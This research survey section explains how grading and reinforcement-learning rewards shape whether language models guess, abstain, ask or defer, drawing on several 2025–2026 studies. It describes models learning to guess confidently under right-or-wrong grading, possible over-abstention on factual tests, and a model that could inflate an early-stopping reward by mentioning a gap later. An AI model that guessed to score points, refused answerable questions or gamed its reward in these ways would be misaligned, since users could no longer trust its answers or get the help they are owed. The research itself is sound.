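If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. The penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so it would be low for the question about John's apples and high for the one about the dog's prednisone.

The model can also ask a clarifying question. If the user's reply is certain to settle the answer, and the delay and annoyance subtract *a* points, asking earns 1 − *a*. That beats abstaining whenever *a* is below 1, and it beats the 1-in-8 guess with no penalty whenever *a* is below 7/8. But a test that marks only the first reply gives a clarifying question 0 points, the same as a wrong answer.

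Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such tests are the main reason models keep guessing. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, where c is 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

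They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only above that threshold. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently an error).

The argument fits knowledge gaps better than information gaps. Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and response alone, so they leave out cases such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. An underspecified question also has no right answer to reward, so a developer has to count abstaining as the right response.

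### How the scoring changes a model

Reinforcement learning turns these scores into habits. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward r with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Training makes responses with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose a model gives one right answer to a hard question, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know" (the counts are invented):

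| Response | Reward, no penalty | A | Reward, c = 1 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one) | 1 | 2.65 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Wrong (five) | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Abstains (two) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly, and encourages only the lucky guess. If none of the eight responses is right, all the rewards are equal, so training does not make abstaining more probable. A penalty of 1 point is enough to do so.

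Another approach has the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, with every answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, subtracts a penalty for misjudged confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

R = 1(right) − (q − 1(right))²

where 1(right) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. The squared penalty never exceeds 1, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, an honest answer at p = 0.5 would earn about −0.19, and a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence would earn about 0.

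*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that this reward made stated confidence more accurate without much loss of correct answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it less accurate. A program can then withhold any answer whose q is below c/(1 + c). A developer could also train on underspecified questions and count every answer to them as wrong, which would reward a stated confidence of 0.

### The hallucination tax

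Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary rewards affect abstention. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% before training to 8% after. All four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions, a drop the researchers call the hallucination tax.

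This drop is much larger than the one or two points that the Tülu models lost in *AbstentionBench* after training with checkable rewards. The tests differ in several ways, and Shi's counts only the exact reply "I don't know", so a model that explained what was missing and gave no answer would fail it.

To undo the damage, Shi and colleagues replaced some training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini. The changes included deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague, and removing the question. The researchers reviewed a sample and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes correct, so perhaps one in eight of the new problems had the wrong label.

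In one of their examples, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive whole numbers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the list starts at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without the starting point, lists that begin at 10, 18 or 27 also fit, with 40, 21 or 37 erased, respectively. The model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on unanswerable problems replied "I don't know". It was right to abstain, but its stated reason, that infinitely many lists would fit, was wrong because only four do.

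The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The first three columns of results are refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last is accuracy on GSM8K. All are percentages:

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 |
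| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 |

The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions but lost a few points on GSM8K. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, possibly because it had almost stopped refusing and its samples contained too few refusals to reward. At 30%, it refused about 90% of the time. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

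The gains on factual questions are striking because all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. But the factual test set contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The 99% in the table may therefore reflect a good deal of over-abstention.

### Judging first, then solving

Gu and colleagues designed their training for models that detect missing information but answer anyway. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it starts solving it. The model first writes a short, marked block with three parts: what the question gives, whether those facts determine a single answer, and the verdict "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must immediately stop reasoning and tell the user what is missing.

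In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark and eats two slices, and the user asks how many slices are left. In the block, the model lists these facts and notes that nothing connects the fractions to a number of slices. It then declines to answer because it does not know how many slices the whole pizza had.

The training has two stages. The model first imitates 1,091 responses that GPT-5.2 wrote in this format. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts:

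- 1 point for following the format.
- 1 point if the final response agrees with the verdict.
- A score for the response itself, which counts only if the model has earned both of those points.
- Up to 0.1 points either way for length, on failed attempts only. Shorter attempts do better if the model should have abstained, and longer ones if it should have found an answer.

Their score for the response differs from Shi's in one respect:

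| Question and response | Shi | Gu |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 1 | 1 |
| Answerable, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Answerable, abstains | 0 | −1 |
| Underspecified, answers | 0 | 0 |
| Underspecified, abstains | 1 | 1 |

Let u be the probability that a question is underspecified, and p the chance that the model solves it if it is not. Under Shi's scoring, abstaining scores u on average and answering scores (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better if u > p/(1 + p). Under Gu's scoring, abstaining is better if u > (1 + p)/(2 + p). For a model that always solves answerable questions (p = 1), the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3.

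If a question is certainly answerable, neither scoring scheme ever favours abstaining, however hard the question is, and Gu's deducts a point for it. Both therefore train a model to abstain when facts are missing, but not when the problem is complete and the model can't solve it.

### A prompt compared with training

Gu and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One was a prompt that told the model to check that it had all the necessary information, to point out anything missing, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. The other was reinforcement learning on the same problems with only the score in the table above. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on incomplete mathematics problems and four parts of *AbstentionBench*, including medical questions. The figures are percentages of the underspecified questions:

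| Method | DeepSeek, detected | DeepSeek, abstained | Qwen3, detected | Qwen3, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 21.1 |
| Prompt to check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The prompt nearly tripled DeepSeek's abstention rate and more than tripled Qwen3's, without any training, tree or graph. On DeepSeek, it performed exactly as well as plain reinforcement learning. The prompted model detected fewer gaps than the trained one but abstained on a larger share of those it detected (93% versus 81%).

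After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained almost as often as they noticed a gap. The training also greatly increased the number of gaps DeepSeek noticed. It did not do the same for Qwen3, which had already noticed 72.8% with the prompt alone. Instead, it made Qwen3 abstain more often when it noticed a gap, which raised its abstention rate by less than seven points over the prompt.

Training cost more on complete questions, as these percentages show:

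| Method | DeepSeek, answered | DeepSeek, correct | Qwen3, answered | Qwen3, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 100.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Prompt to check first | 99.6 | 89.1 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 99.4 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 92.4 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

This trade-off, which Gu and colleagues call mild, may be larger than it looks. They judged correctness after setting abstentions aside, so the "correct" columns appear to cover only the questions that a model answered. If so, DeepSeek got about 89% of all the complete questions right with the prompt and 80% with Judge-Then-Solve.

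Whether the trained model or the prompt is better depends on how often facts are missing and how serious a mistake is. If half of all questions are underspecified, Judge-Then-Solve scores higher than the prompt on DeepSeek whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. If only one in ten is underspecified, the penalty has to be more than about three points. A medical service might well choose the trained model, and a general assistant might do better with the prompt.

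These results count against the claim that a model must be trained before it can abstain. Both models abstained much more often when the prompt told them to check. But even with that prompt, DeepSeek still answered 47% of the underspecified questions, and training reduced that to under 12%.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt's wording. Gu and colleagues described the Judge-Then-Solve format in the system prompt during training, and none of their published variants is an untrained model given the same description. Some of the improvement might come from the format alone, which a user could describe in any model's prompt, including the prompt for the first thought in a tree.

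Training on problems with missing facts did not seem to make the models worse at difficult mathematics. Gu and colleagues gave the plainly trained models 450 hard, complete problems and eight attempts at each. DeepSeek solved five more than before and Qwen3 two more, which is too few to show an improvement. Pointless hesitation, as judged by another language model, fell by 28% in DeepSeek's reasoning and 40% in Qwen3's.

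### Rewarding a model for stopping sooner

Tsvilodub and colleagues also rewarded models for stopping once they had noticed that something was missing. The researchers first asked people to decide whether questions were answerable, and then to give the answer or describe what was missing. The 83 participants who passed the attention checks performed well above chance, though they were better at recognising answerable questions than unanswerable ones. They took about as long over both kinds.

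All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants did. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, who first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between two labels. The models had to write a free response, although they were prompted to abstain if information was missing.

The new reward depends on how much of the reasoning comes after the gap is first mentioned. If a chain has n sentences and the model first mentions the missing information in sentence k, then

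r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then abstains earns 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models mostly shortened the rest of the chain instead.

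They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. For comparison, they also trained copies with a reward for accuracy alone, and with a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for every token above a minimum length:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable |
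|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Accuracy only | −2 points | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Accuracy and length | −9 points | 243 | 275 |
| Accuracy and early stopping | −3 points | 591 | 689 |

The early-stopping reward raised abstention recall by an average of 17.5 points, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 14.7%). But all three rewards improved recall, including the one that ignored length, so most of the benefit probably came from including unanswerable questions and counting abstention as correct. Rewarding early stopping mainly shortened the reasoning, and it harmed ordinary answers much less than a simple length penalty did.

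The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks but did not overlap. Tsvilodub and colleagues also kept the prompt's warning about missing information throughout, so their results show what training adds to that warning, but not how the models would behave without it.

### Handing a decision to someone better placed

None of the training described so far teaches a model to defer. To defer well, a system has to compare its own chance of being right with someone else's. Zellinger and Thomson avoided this comparison in *Fail Fast, or Ask* by assuming an expert who is always right.

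Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built the comparison into the training of a simple classifier. For each case i, let mᵢ be the model's prediction, hᵢ the human's and yᵢ the truth. The variable sᵢ is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides for itself. Training minimises the loss of the whole system:

Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) L(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ L(yᵢ, hᵢ)]

where L measures how wrong a prediction is. An older method, rejection learning, replaces the human's loss with a fixed charge for every case passed on. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the human is equally reliable on every case, as Zellinger and Thomson's perfect expert would be.

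Their example is a model that looks for skin cancer and is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send all of these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the decision itself. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should send those cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

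The scoring rule from the start of this section extends to this choice. Let pₘ and pₕ be the chances that the model and the human are right, and let k be the cost of the human's time in points. Deferring beats answering if

pₕ − pₘ > k/(1 + c)

If the scoring deducts half a point for the human's time and nothing for mistakes, the human has to be 50 percentage points more likely than the model to be right for deferring to be worthwhile. With a penalty of 9 points per mistake, an advantage of 5 percentage points is enough.

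Madras and colleagues tested their method on records of criminal defendants and of patients. A second classifier with some extra information simulated the human. In one experiment, they made this simulated human unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions for younger defendants or male patients. The trained system deferred fewer cases from those groups and more from the others. On the defendants' records, the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone, even though the simulated human was less accurate overall than the model.

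No real people took part, and the models were small networks that chose between two outcomes. But the method shows that a language model would need some evidence of how reliable the other person is to defer well. A tree or graph of its own thoughts does not contain that evidence. Training on records of people's past decisions could supply it, as could a line in the prompt saying that the vet has the dog's weight on file.

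Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, gave a language-model agent real experts to consult in the computer game Minecraft. The agent might try to mine stone with its bare hands, which the game does not allow, or wander about on the surface without realising that it should dig down. Ten experienced players helped it with 15 tasks. These are the results for the hardest ones:

| Version | Success rate | Expert's time per task |
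|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10% | – |
| Expert reads the agent's log and advises | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Trained model questions the expert | 82% | 79 seconds |

Training improved how the agent questioned the expert. A separate model learned, through reinforcement learning on multi-step factual questions, to query an outside source and combine the replies into a plan. In Minecraft, it queried the expert instead, although its training had included nothing about the game.

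However, the agent did not learn when to ask, because a fixed rule called the expert after more than three failed attempts. In a test on making a stone pickaxe, raising the threshold from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. At thresholds above three, the success rate fell sharply.

A rule like this works in a game because a program can detect failure, such as the agent having no stone after a set number of steps. A wrong dose of prednisone looks just like a right one when the model writes it, so counting failures would never prompt the model to ask for the dog's weight. The Minecraft agent also had knowledge gaps, which many players could have filled, rather than an information gap like the dog's weight.

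### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers of commercial models also publish aims for this behaviour. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to act. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guidelines in an earlier edition, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask about them as appropriate. This is close to the cost rule, because an assumption matters more when a wrong one would lead to a harmful action.

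OpenAI published an updated edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new edition's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

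A written aim does not change a model until the model is trained to follow it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec. The company is exploring training methods to help models absorb the Spec's principles.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar in practice to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. When information is missing, the difficult cases are usually those where it is unclear whether the gap matters enough to interrupt the user.
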